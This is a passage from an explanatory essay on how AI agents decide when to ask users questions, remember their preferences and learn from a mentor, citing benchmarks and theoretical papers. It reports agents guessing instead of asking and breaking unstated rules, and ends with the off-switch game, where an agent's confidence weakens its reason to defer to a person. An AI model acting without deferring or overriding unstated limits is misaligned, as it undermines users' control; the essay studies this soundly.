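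On VeriOS-Bench, which includes many situations where an agent should not simply carry on, the trained agent chose the correct next action 68.98% of the time. The best of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 54.01%, and GPT-4o scored 40.64%. The scoring gives every mistake the same weight and doesn't distinguish needless questions from missed ones, so it doesn't show whether the agent asks too often or too rarely. An agent trained this way will reproduce the judgement of the people who labelled the screenshots, and they had to decide how much doubt justified a question without knowing what any particular user had at stake.

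Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Li and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong give separate scores for how the model asks and when it asks. A fixed second model estimates the likelihood of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the difference is the score for how the model asks. The model also gains or loses points for when it asks, according to a label that marks whether the query was ambiguous.

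*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise values a question by how far it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide for the shop. The agent may be unable to predict what colour of tissue paper the owner likes around a replacement pan, and asking would remove all of that uncertainty, but a wrong guess would hardly matter to her. The paper adds the condition that the question should improve the agent's later actions, which partly restores the role of *L* in the formula.

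Extra questions can hurt an agent's work even if the user doesn't mind answering them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had agents ask a simulated user questions before starting programming tasks. Their performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, because the replies filled the model's input with irrelevant or unusable information.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

To test this, researchers usually take a task that an agent can do, remove something from the instructions and watch what happens. *When and What to Ask* (2026) does this with ordinary question-and-answer sets. Another model plays the user, reveals only what the tested model explicitly asks for, and grades the final answer.

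How often an agent asks about vague instructions is a poor measure by itself, since an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents another training method, therefore reports two figures. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Some competing methods asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how accurately they judged when to ask.

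Those are single instructions, and longer work gives an agent more chances to make mistakes that nobody notices. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from office, programming and tool-use tasks, then ran agents several times on each version to see whether the missing detail mattered. In some cases the agents always failed without it, and in others they worked it out. Some agents then received an ask-a-human tool, with a simulated user who knew the missing details. Models completed the following shares of the tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts:

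| Model | Full instructions | Two details missing | Two details missing, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Letting the models ask questions recovered between half and two thirds of what they had lost. (The three scores of 100% partly reflect the choice of tasks, since the researchers kept only those that these models could already do.) GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to, while the Gemini models asked too little and gained least from the tool when two details were missing. The success rate makes GPT-5.2's frequent questions look better than its user might find them, because it counts the benefit of asking but not the interruption. Pu and colleagues measured the gain per question separately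 and left combining the two measures into one decision rule for later work.

They also noticed that agents could have more trouble with a vague reference than with a missing one. When an instruction mentioned "the file" without saying which one, agents often assumed they knew and carried on, but they were more likely to notice the gap when the instruction didn't mention a file at all.

A larger and more recent experiment found the opposite: on average, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested GLM-5.3, two DeepSeek V4 models and two versions of GPT-5.6, each in four harnesses. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent could do or open) were ambiguous or missing. Every model attempted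 each version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Missing or unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Some runs were incomplete because the agent stopped to ask a question, which may have been the right thing to do, and nobody in the experiment replied. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points.

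To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. This favors the agents, because it assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information. Even so, most of the estimated benefit came from agents completing work they had left unfinished, and most of the broken rules stayed broken. Once agents got credit for their questions, they did better on tasks with no stated goal than on tasks with an ambiguous one, which reversed the original order. A missing rule, however, was still worse than a vague one. This suggests that the shop owner is better off giving the agent a vaguely worded limit on refunds than no limit.

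How often agents asked and how much asking was estimated to help varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. If an agent never asks, changing the harness may therefore help more than paying for a better model.

The 73-point fall needs some care, because the researchers still marked agents against rules they had deleted entirely, and a person might have broken those rules too. The refund agent is in the same position, though. An unclear goal tends to stop an agent, which gives it a reason to ask, whereas a missing rule lets it finish the job. Most of the owner's tacit preferences are like missing rules. If she has never mentioned that she doesn't refund the original postage, nothing in a customer's request will stop the agent from refunding it, and the agent may be confident that it handled the case correctly.

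## How answers become a lasting record of what someone wants

Suppose the agent asks about the customer who wrote from hospital on day thirty-four, and the shop owner tells it to pay. A week later, another customer returns a casserole on day thirty-six because an airline cancelled her flight home. The argument's third premise is that the first answer helps with the second request. For that to happen, the answer has to be stored as a text note or as a change to the model's weights.

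### Keeping the answers as notes

Liang and colleagues, who created the example of Kate and her changing taste in drinks, built a full version of the note-taking route called PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback). Its preference record is a small database of short, plain-English notes on what the agent has learned about people's wants, with a separate set for each user. Each note has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the program can measure how similar two texts are.

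When a request arrives, the program computes an embedding of the request and its setting, then finds the few notes with the nearest embeddings. A language model summarizes whatever in those notes is relevant to the task, or indicates that nothing is. The agent receives this summary instead of the whole record. For the casserole, the search might return one note about the hospital patient and another about chipped enamel, and the summary would leave out the enamel.

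If the notes don't settle what the user prefers, the agent asks her one question, and the program saves her answer before the agent acts. She can still send a correction afterwards.

A language model first checks whether a reply contains anything personal to the user, which filters out a plain "thank you". If the reply passes, the model condenses it into one note, and the program searches the record for the most similar note. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, the model merges the two notes into new text that replaces the old note. Otherwise, the program adds the new note to the record.

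How many later cases an answer covers depends heavily on that merge. Suppose the record contains "waive the deadline for illness", and the owner now approves the refund for the cancelled flight. A good merge might read "waive the deadline when something outside the customer's control caused the delay". "Waive the deadline for illness and cancelled flights" would be too narrow to cover a postal strike, and "waive the deadline for a good reason" would allow more than she agreed to. Because the new text replaces the old, the agent can't return to her two decisions to work out a better rule.

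A merge can also lose preferences nobody meant to change. In one of PAHF's examples, the agent's summary for a user called Avery lists herbal tea as the favourite and iced tea as the preference when thirsty. Avery then reports switching from herbal tea to coffee, and the next summary mentions only coffee. Avery had not withdrawn the preference for iced tea, so either the merge deleted it or the later summary left it out.

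### When the record goes out of date

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two kinds of task. In the household tasks, a robot fetched things or put them away for 40 simulated users, whose preferences had exceptions. Alex, for example, usually drank black coffee, but had herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shopping tasks, an agent working for 20 simulated users chose one of three products or bought nothing, and a single disliked feature made a product the wrong choice.

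The experiment had four phases. The agent began with an empty record and learned from its users. It then took a test of new requests without help. In the third phase, the original tasks returned but the users' preferences had changed, which researchers call preference drift. The household users' preferences were reversed, so a drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink, while the shoppers' preferences were reshuffled at random. The agent had a chance to learn the new preferences before taking a second test in the fourth phase.

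Four versions of the agent, all running on GPT-4o, took part. One had no memory. The others kept notes, but one could only ask questions beforehand, one could only receive corrections afterwards, and one could do both. They completed the following percentages of the test tasks correctly:

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
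|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The household results before the change support the third premise, since the agent with both kinds of feedback scored more than twice as high as the one without memory. But some of the test requests were close to the training ones. Avery asked for a favourite drink in both, in slightly different words and with nearly the same drinks on the counter. A note that helps with a reworded request might still not help an agent apply what it learned from a hospital stay to a cancelled flight.

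After the household users changed their minds, the agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7%, below the 44.8% of the agent with no memory. It could have asked about the new preferences throughout the third phase but rarely did. Like Kate's agent, it had notes that seemed to answer each request, so it detected no ambiguity and kept making the same mistakes. An agent that carefully weighed the value of each question could stop asking for much the same reason.

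The result held with different models. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the scores were 35.1% with questions only and 44.8% with no memory. When GPT-4.1 played the users instead, they were 30.4% and 42.7%. The size of the harm probably depends on the preferences, though, because an outdated note does less damage when the agent would have guessed poorly without it. Here the agent without memory did better after the users' tastes changed, even though it had learned nothing, perhaps because the original tastes were deliberately unusual and their opposites were easier to guess.

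In shopping, by contrast, the score of the agent that could only ask questions rose from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, more than twice that of the agent with no memory. Reshuffling may have left some of its old notes correct by chance. Each product also had three features that mattered, and the agent could ask only one question per task, so gaps in its record may have kept it asking. All three agents with notes did much better on the second shopping test than on the first, so the new preferences may also have been easier to learn.

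Corrections alone worked nearly as well as the combination on the tests, but those scores don't count the mistakes an agent makes before it is corrected, which in the shop would be wrong refunds.

Liang and colleagues also prove two propositions about why an agent needs both kinds of feedback. One concerns an agent that is never in doubt while its user's preferences change. The requests don't reveal the change, so without corrections the agent behaves the same way no matter when the change happens. Suppose the owner reverses a policy once during 100 refund requests, and the reversal is equally likely to come at any point. An agent that stuck to the old policy would get about 50 wrong on average. Without corrections, its best strategy would be to switch policies halfway through, and it would still get 25 wrong on average. With 1,000 requests, those numbers would be ten times larger. An agent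 that updated its record after the first mistake would get only one wrong, however many requests there were.

The other proposition covers the case where preferences stay the same but some requests are ambiguous. If the agent never asks beforehand, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. If it asks *k* well-chosen questions about each one, and each question has *m* possible answers, its chance of a mistake falls to at most 1/*m*<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, two questions with four possible answers each would leave at most a 1 in 16 chance of a mistake.

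Both results make the generous assumptions that users answer truthfully, that each answer rules out most of the remaining ways to be wrong, and that a correction reveals the right action after every mistake. If the owner checked only one refund in ten, the agent could repeat an error many times before she noticed it. The proposition about questions also treats the share of ambiguous requests as fixed, so it shows only that a question helps with the current request. The third premise depends on how much the answer also clarifies the next one.

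The simulated users also gave helpful explanations. When Avery rejected the herbal tea, Avery explained that the preference had changed, so the agent learned that its note was out of date and not merely incomplete. A real person might say only "not that one". PAHF also cannot handle contradictory or mistaken feedback, a limitation that Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

Sudden, complete reversals may be rare outside experiments. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) used a million records of real users' engagement with online content to follow 1,554 sustained interests. In 77% of cases the user kept coming back to the subject, in 8% a new interest was growing, and in 13% an old one was fading. These figures describe what people paid attention to, which may change differently from how they judge refunds. But a fading preference would be hard for PAHF to catch, because there may be no single moment when the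 user notices a mistake and corrects it. For example, the shop owner might grow slightly less generous each month without announcing a new policy.

### Training the answers into the model

An agent could instead learn from the owner's answers by changing its weights. The writer Gwern Branwen proposes this in *Guardian Angels* (2026), an essay about models that each learn to emulate one person's values and preferences. He complains that correcting an ordinary chatbot is wasted effort, because its weights don't change and it may repeat the mistake in the next session. Written instructions can help, but each one takes up room in the model's input and may have unwanted effects elsewhere.

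Under his proposal, a developer first trains a model on everything available about its principal, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions. The model then keeps training as new text arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Because language models learn by predicting the next token, training on the principal's answer to a question makes that answer more probable in similar circumstances. Mixing a little older material into each round of training should stop the model from losing its other abilities.

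Branwen suggests deciding when to ask by training several copies of the model separately and comparing their predictions of what the principal would say. If the copies agree, the system can act, and if they disagree, it should ask. He expects many questions at first, declining towards a few hard ones a day. He does not want the number to reach zero, and argues that a system that never asks is "not trustworthy".

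This is close to the argument for gradual transfer, but it is only a proposal. Branwen is exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing, and reports no measurements from it. He has also founded a startup to build such systems. He estimates that continual training would more than triple the cost of running a model. He thinks designers should plan for a system that costs over $1,000 a month, which few small shops would pay for help with refunds.

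*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of the idea. A second model uses the user's next message to score the agent's last response as good, bad or neutral. If the message also explains what the agent should have done, the second model turns it into a short hint, such as "check the file first". The system then compares the probabilities that the agent's model gives to each token with and without the hint, and trains the model to behave without the hint as it would with it.

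The researchers tried this with three simulated users who wanted help with school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in the opening message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

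When the system trained a separate model for each user, it needed 15.0 sessions on average. Two systems that kept notes, Mem0 and Cognee, each needed 15.1. Training one model on all three users reduced the average to 10.3, compared with 14.5 for Mem0 and 14.9 for Cognee. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' goals were related, so that learning about one helped with the others.

For a single shopkeeper, the experiment gives little reason to expect an agent to learn faster by updating its weights than by keeping notes. Sharing a model with other shops might help, but their answers would then also affect how the model handled her refunds. The preferences in the experiment were also unusually simple. A response counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and as friendly if it included phrases like "well done!". The agent ran on a small model with four billion parameters, although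 the method also worked on one with 32 billion.

A model trained on an answer may not apply it to new cases. Branwen acknowledges that a model may memorise a text and fail to use it when a question comes in a different form. *ForgetBench* (2026) found this problem with methods that edit individual facts into a model's weights. With one family of these methods, models recalled the edited answers when asked the original question, but much less reliably when it was reworded. An agent trained on the hospital case might therefore decide that case correctly and still refuse the customer with the cancelled flight. Branwen proposes having the model write paraphrases, analyses and questions about each new text, then training it on those as well. To write them, the model would have to interpret her answer, much as PAHF does when it writes a note.

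### Reading, editing and undoing what an agent has learned

Text notes are easier for the owner to check because she can read and correct them. If the agent's weights held her preferences instead, she would have to infer what it had learned by giving it invented refund requests, and she could easily miss the one that exposed a mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of trying to find where a model's weights hold a user's birthday. It says most deployed agents use stores that people can read because information in weights is hard to inspect, delete and update.

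Anyone with access to a text file can change it. In a shop with four staff, one of them could make the policy more generous without telling the owner. Changing a model's weights takes a training run, so casual edits are less likely, but the owner would need help from whoever ran the training to fix a mistake.

Undoing a lesson is the hardest of these to do with weights. Training on one answer changes many weights at once, and later training changes them again, so a developer can't simply subtract the answer afterwards. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a trade-off in which memory in weights can avoid the need to search through notes, but makes a lesson harder to trace to its source or delete precisely. Branwen's design offers a partial remedy. It keeps a chronological log of everything the system has learned from, so a developer could leave out one mistaken answer and train the model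 again from the start, although this would be slow and expensive for a small correction.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, are working on a more direct solution, a small controller with two million parameters that decides what a model should store in its weights, how deeply and for how long. Their tests check whether the model recalls a fact while it is valid and stops giving it as an answer once it has expired. This could help with temporary rules, such as a longer return period at Christmas, but a person or system still has to judge correctly when a preference has lapsed.

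Notes can also be hard to undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds that the research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. It warns that a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it, and that an old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the request better. If the agent has already merged the hospital decision into a general rule, deleting the original conversation won't change the rule.

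The agent also might not follow a note. Claude Code writes notes for itself from users' corrections and preferences, and loads them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic says that Claude treats these notes as context. It tells developers to use a separate program that runs before the tool call if they need to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. So the owner could read "never refund postage" in the file and still find that the agent had refunded it.

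### Remembering how someone wants to be helped

The owner has preferences about how the agent works with her as well as about refunds. She may want it to check with her before it writes to a customer but not before it files a return. If it can't remember that, it will keep interrupting her even if it understands her policy well. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents learn such preferences. In PrefIx, the same team had earlier tested whether agents could infer them within a single task.

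MemPABench, a new test, follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users' personalities are based on characters in two television comedies, with identifying details changed so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of the characters. Each user has 14 preferences about how to be helped, such as how long replies should be and how much the agent may do without approval. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, though the two are often the same. In five of the sessions, an unwelcome result leads the user to change a setting.

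The users never named their settings, so the agent had to infer them from the users' reactions. In one session, the agent sent a text message for a user without checking, and the user objected that outgoing messages needed approval first. After all 99 sessions, the agent received a new task for each of the 28 combinations of preference and context. It could no longer see the earlier conversations, only what its memory system supplied, and it had to state which setting it chose. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

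Li and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with four memory systems. The simplest system condensed old conversations into a text file, which the agent read in full every time. The other three searched for relevant entries. One searched the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS searched memories that a language model had extracted from those messages.

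Without any memory, the models chose the right setting 49.6% of the time on average. The plain file raised this to 59.2% and beat having no memory in 14 of the 16 pairings of user and model. The three search systems scored 49.9%, 50.0% and 50.0%, so four months of reactions barely improved their accuracy.

The systems often saved a preference but failed to find it when it was needed. In samples of what the agents saw just before choosing, a preference that applied to the case appeared in 60 of 111 with the plain file, but in only 7 of 334 with the search systems. For example, one user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted, and all the systems had stored the objection. When a similar choice came up later, the raw-message search found the old reminder but not the objection, and the agent again chose to contact the user unprompted.

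A search compares the new message with the stored notes, and a complaint about reminders may have little in common with a message about something else. PAHF also searched its notes, but a request for a drink resembles a note about drinks. Similarly, a search may easily find the owner's verdicts on late returns when another late return arrives, but it may miss her wish to approve outgoing emails. Li and colleagues note that, in another benchmark, agents with Mem0, MemOS or plain retrieval correctly answered most questions about the content a user liked.

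Searching old records can still fail for that sort of preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user whose diet changes over time. One memory system kept a running summary, crossed out spicy food and pork when she stopped eating them, and added her new tastes. A system that searched old records did worse over her 20 tasks, mostly because it failed to retrieve preferences it had stored. This example covers only one user, but the larger test showed the same pattern.

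Reading the whole file solves the problem of finding a preference, at least while the file is short enough. In MemPABench, however, it often led agents to apply a preference in the wrong part of the user's life. One user wanted the agent to handle personal tasks one at a time, and the file recorded this under a general heading. When the user later corrected the agent on a work task, the file recorded the correction as a narrow exception. Three of the four models handled the user's work tasks one at a time in every repeat of the test, although the user wanted them organised together.

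Li and colleagues looked at preferences whose settings differed between work and personal contexts. Agents with the file carried a setting from one context into the other in 26.9% of these cases, compared with 6.0% for agents without memory, which sometimes happened to choose the same setting for both. Agents with the file chose correctly in both contexts only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. The file was more useful for keeping up with changes, but agents with it still chose correctly both before and after a change only 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory.

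When the researchers told the models the correct preference setting, the models almost always selected it but didn't always follow it in their replies. For five settings that gave particular trouble, telling the models raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that another model judged to follow the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. For example, one model correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

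Two of those five settings concerned how to ask for missing information, either all at once or one question at a time. The models mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. So an owner could tell an agent exactly how to ask, see the preference recorded correctly, and still get a guess. Better notes can't fix that, because the model's training has already given it a habit of guessing.

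More capable models might do better, but the results give no clear reason to expect it. The four models' ranking on these preferences did not follow their general capability, though the four did not include the strongest models now available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the memory file for all of them, and a better model might have kept work and personal preferences apart. PAHF's evidence is older still, though the full system's household score before the change rose from 70.5% to 82.3% when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o.

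Newer models would not make up for feedback that people never give. The simulated users in MemPABench had to react whenever the agent's behaviour touched on the preference being tested, specifically accepting it if it was right and objecting in some form if it was wrong. Real people often don't react. If the owner is tired of being asked about chipped enamel, she may still answer without mentioning the interruption. Her reply would give the agent a useful note about enamel, but no sign that she would have preferred it not to ask.

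## Why questions become rarer, and how they can stop too soon

An agent can always ask fewer questions by guessing more. The argument's fourth premise is harder to satisfy because it requires that errors not become more common as questions decrease. Researchers have proved that a learner can achieve this under certain conditions, but also that it can stop asking too soon and keep a false belief permanently. The owner would see questions become rarer in both cases.

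### Learning from a mentor when some mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of cases. In each case it can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through that case without a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The agent never observes these payoffs, so it can learn only by asking.

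Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in one case, and the agent has to get through every case, so its overall score is the product of its payoffs. An agent that scores 0.999 on each of 1,000 cases has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, which lets a learner make up for a terrible mistake by doing well later.

Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole series minus the agent's. If the mentor would have had a 98% chance and the agent has 95%, the regret is 0.03. The goal is for both regret and the query rate to approach zero as the series gets longer. A careless mentor makes this goal easy to meet, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor.

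Plaut and colleagues first show that the goal is impossible in general. If the query rate approaches zero, in the worst case regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible cases into many sections, and the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in any other. Suppose a million cases fall evenly across 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

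An owner like that would have thousands of unrelated opinions about refunds. The favourable result excludes her, because it requires the agent to start with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and it limits how varied that set can be. One measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. If all the candidates are simple deadlines, the VC dimension is 1, because no deadline would accept a return on day 40 and refuse one on day 35. The result also assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar case does little harm, and the possible harm grows with the difference between the cases.

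The agent can fail to learn even a simple deadline if the cases arrive in an unlucky order. In an example from *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), each new case falls exactly halfway across the range where the boundary might still lie. For each one, the agent must either ask, which adds to its losses, or take an even chance of being wrong, so its losses never level off. Real customers' requests don't arrive in this pattern, and if deadlines are in whole days, a 30-day range would narrow to a single possible deadline after about five requests. Plaut and colleagues exclude such sequences by requiring either some randomness in the cases or a stricter limit on the candidate policies.

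### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In a random share of cases, it asks the mentor however familiar the case is, then reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. It usually chooses an action by drawing a policy at random, favouring those with more weight. It then finds the most similar case in which the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

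Suppose the chosen policy recommends a refund for the customer whose flight was cancelled. The agent looks for the closest earlier case in which the owner paid. If that is the hospital patient, the case might be close enough for the agent to give the refund without asking. If it is someone whom the shop charged twice, the agent asks. The search for a precedent limits the size of the few mistakes that the weights don't prevent.

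With these two parts, regret and the query rate both approach zero, but the query rate does so very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each case and there are *T* cases, the algorithm asks at random in a share *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup> of them. For a million cases, that is 10% if one number describes a case and 72% if ten numbers do. The algorithm sets this share at the start, based on the length of the job, so random questions are rarer in longer jobs but don't become rarer as a job goes on. Plaut and colleagues designed the algorithm to prove that success is possible, and a practical one might need far fewer questions. Still, the theorem gives the shop owner no reason to expect many fewer questions in her first year.

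In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same cases whatever the agent does. Real actions can change what happens next. An insulted supplier, for example, may never call back. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where this can happen. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help from a mentor.

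Some earlier guarantees measured only how well an agent acted in the situations it ended up in. An agent in Hell would get a perfect score, because no action there would make any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards. They prove that the average regret per step and the query rate can both approach zero, even if the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice.

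The first step of the proof takes an algorithm that learns well when someone reveals the right action after every case, and converts it into one that learns only from the answers it requests. The second adds the rule about unfamiliar cases, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with that guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor in an irreversible environment, so the algorithm needs no further changes. The agent still needs local generalization and a suitable set of candidate policies.

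It also needs someone to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The agent can still learn if enough cases resemble what it knows, but if every case is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to find out when acting would help. A refund agent that set aside every odd request would avoid paying the wrong people, but it would never learn how the owner wanted those requests handled.

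### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gets a similar result without measuring how alike two cases are. Its agent keeps many models of the person it imitates and updates the probability of each one whenever it sees that person act. At each step, it gives every possible action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. The agent chooses an action according to those probabilities, and with the remaining probability it asks the person instead.

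Suppose one leading model of the shop owner gives a 90% probability that she would pay a refund and 10% that she would refuse, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The agent takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities and asks with the probability left over, so it pays with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. As bad models drop out, the remaining ones agree more and the agent asks less.

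Cohen and colleagues prove that if you cube the agent's probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all steps, the expected total is finite. The agent's questions must therefore become rarer, though they may never stop. They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the agent in charge.

In their toy example of a tacit preference, an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She chooses features such as a Michelin star with probabilities that suit each client, but she works by intuition and couldn't write those probabilities down. Her imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations become clearly wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in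 only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of requests.

The theorem alone doesn't guarantee a result this good. If all the models start out equally likely, its upper limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> for this example. The theorem also requires one of the agent's models to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. The models can describe people who change over time, so preference drift doesn't necessarily break the guarantee, but one of the models has to include the particular change that occurs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves related guarantees for an agent that pursues rewards and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing them risky. Finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

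### How a learner gets stuck

Economists found the opposite danger while studying sellers who don't know how demand depends on price. Such a seller learns only from the prices it charges. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never learn the true relationship, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) explains. An experiment costs money now, and its benefits come later and count for less, so the best plan can be to stop experimenting and rely on what the seller already believes.

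Harrison and colleagues analyse a short-sighted seller, who always charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next sale. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price *p*, the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9*p* on one curve and 0.8 − 0.3*p* on the other. Both curves give a 50% chance at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing about which is correct.

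A price of 1 also looks the most profitable to a seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing and charges 1 again. A seller who starts at 50:50 always drifts towards that belief if the second curve is correct, and does so half the time if the first is. The best price would have been about 1.33 or 0.78, depending on which curve is correct, so the seller keeps earning less than it could.

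A refund agent can get stuck in a simpler way, because once it stops asking about a rule, it learns nothing from its own refunds about what the owner wants unless she corrects them. Suppose it starts at 50:50 on whether she would accept some kind of late return. It asks each time the question comes up until its chance of error is below 7.5%, the break-even point when a mistake costs $40 and a question costs $3.

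If her answers are right 90% of the time, each one multiplies the odds in favor of the side it supports by nine. When one side is one answer ahead, the odds are 9 to 1 and the chance of error is 10%, so the agent asks again. When one side is two answers ahead, the odds are 81 to 1 and the agent stops. If her answers are right only 70% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the agent keeps asking until one side is three answers ahead.

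| Answers that are right | Lead when the agent stops | Average questions per rule | Chance the rule is wrong | Wrong rules out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% | about 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 6.4 | 7.3% | about 15 |

In both rows the questions stop completely. If each of the 15 wrong rules applies to 20 requests a year, the agent makes 300 wrong decisions a year without being uncertain enough to ask about any of them.

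The agent also has to know how reliable the owner is. If it assumes she is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%, it stops asking once one answer leads by two and gets about 31 of the 200 rules wrong, while still estimating that only two are wrong. The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the agent's wording leads her to misread the question the same way each time, her answers will agree and the agent will be confident in the wrong rule.

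An agent that looked only one answer ahead would do worse. After the first answer, a second that contradicted it would return the agent to 50:50, so no single further answer could improve its next decision. It would stop after one question per rule even if questions were free, and get 20 of the 200 rules wrong with the more reliable owner and 60 with the less reliable one.

### Why confidence weakens the reason to defer

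Asking before acting also gives a person the chance to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to allow this. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much she would value an action. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let her decide. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the action is worth *U*, which may be negative.

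If she approves the action exactly when *U* is not negative, proposing it can never be worse on average than acting at once. For an action that looks good on average, the gain from waiting is

Δ = (probability that *U* is negative) × (average loss when it is).

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, there is a 40% chance that she would dislike it, with an average loss of 20. Booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18, so asking gains 8. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5. If the assistant were certain, asking would gain nothing.

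The game has no penalty for asking a question. If the time Alice spent answering were worth 1 on the same scale, the more confident assistant would book without asking. Wrong answers from Alice also make asking less useful. Asking is still better if she answers wrongly less than about 31% of the time with the wider doubt, or less than about 1.2% with the narrower doubt.

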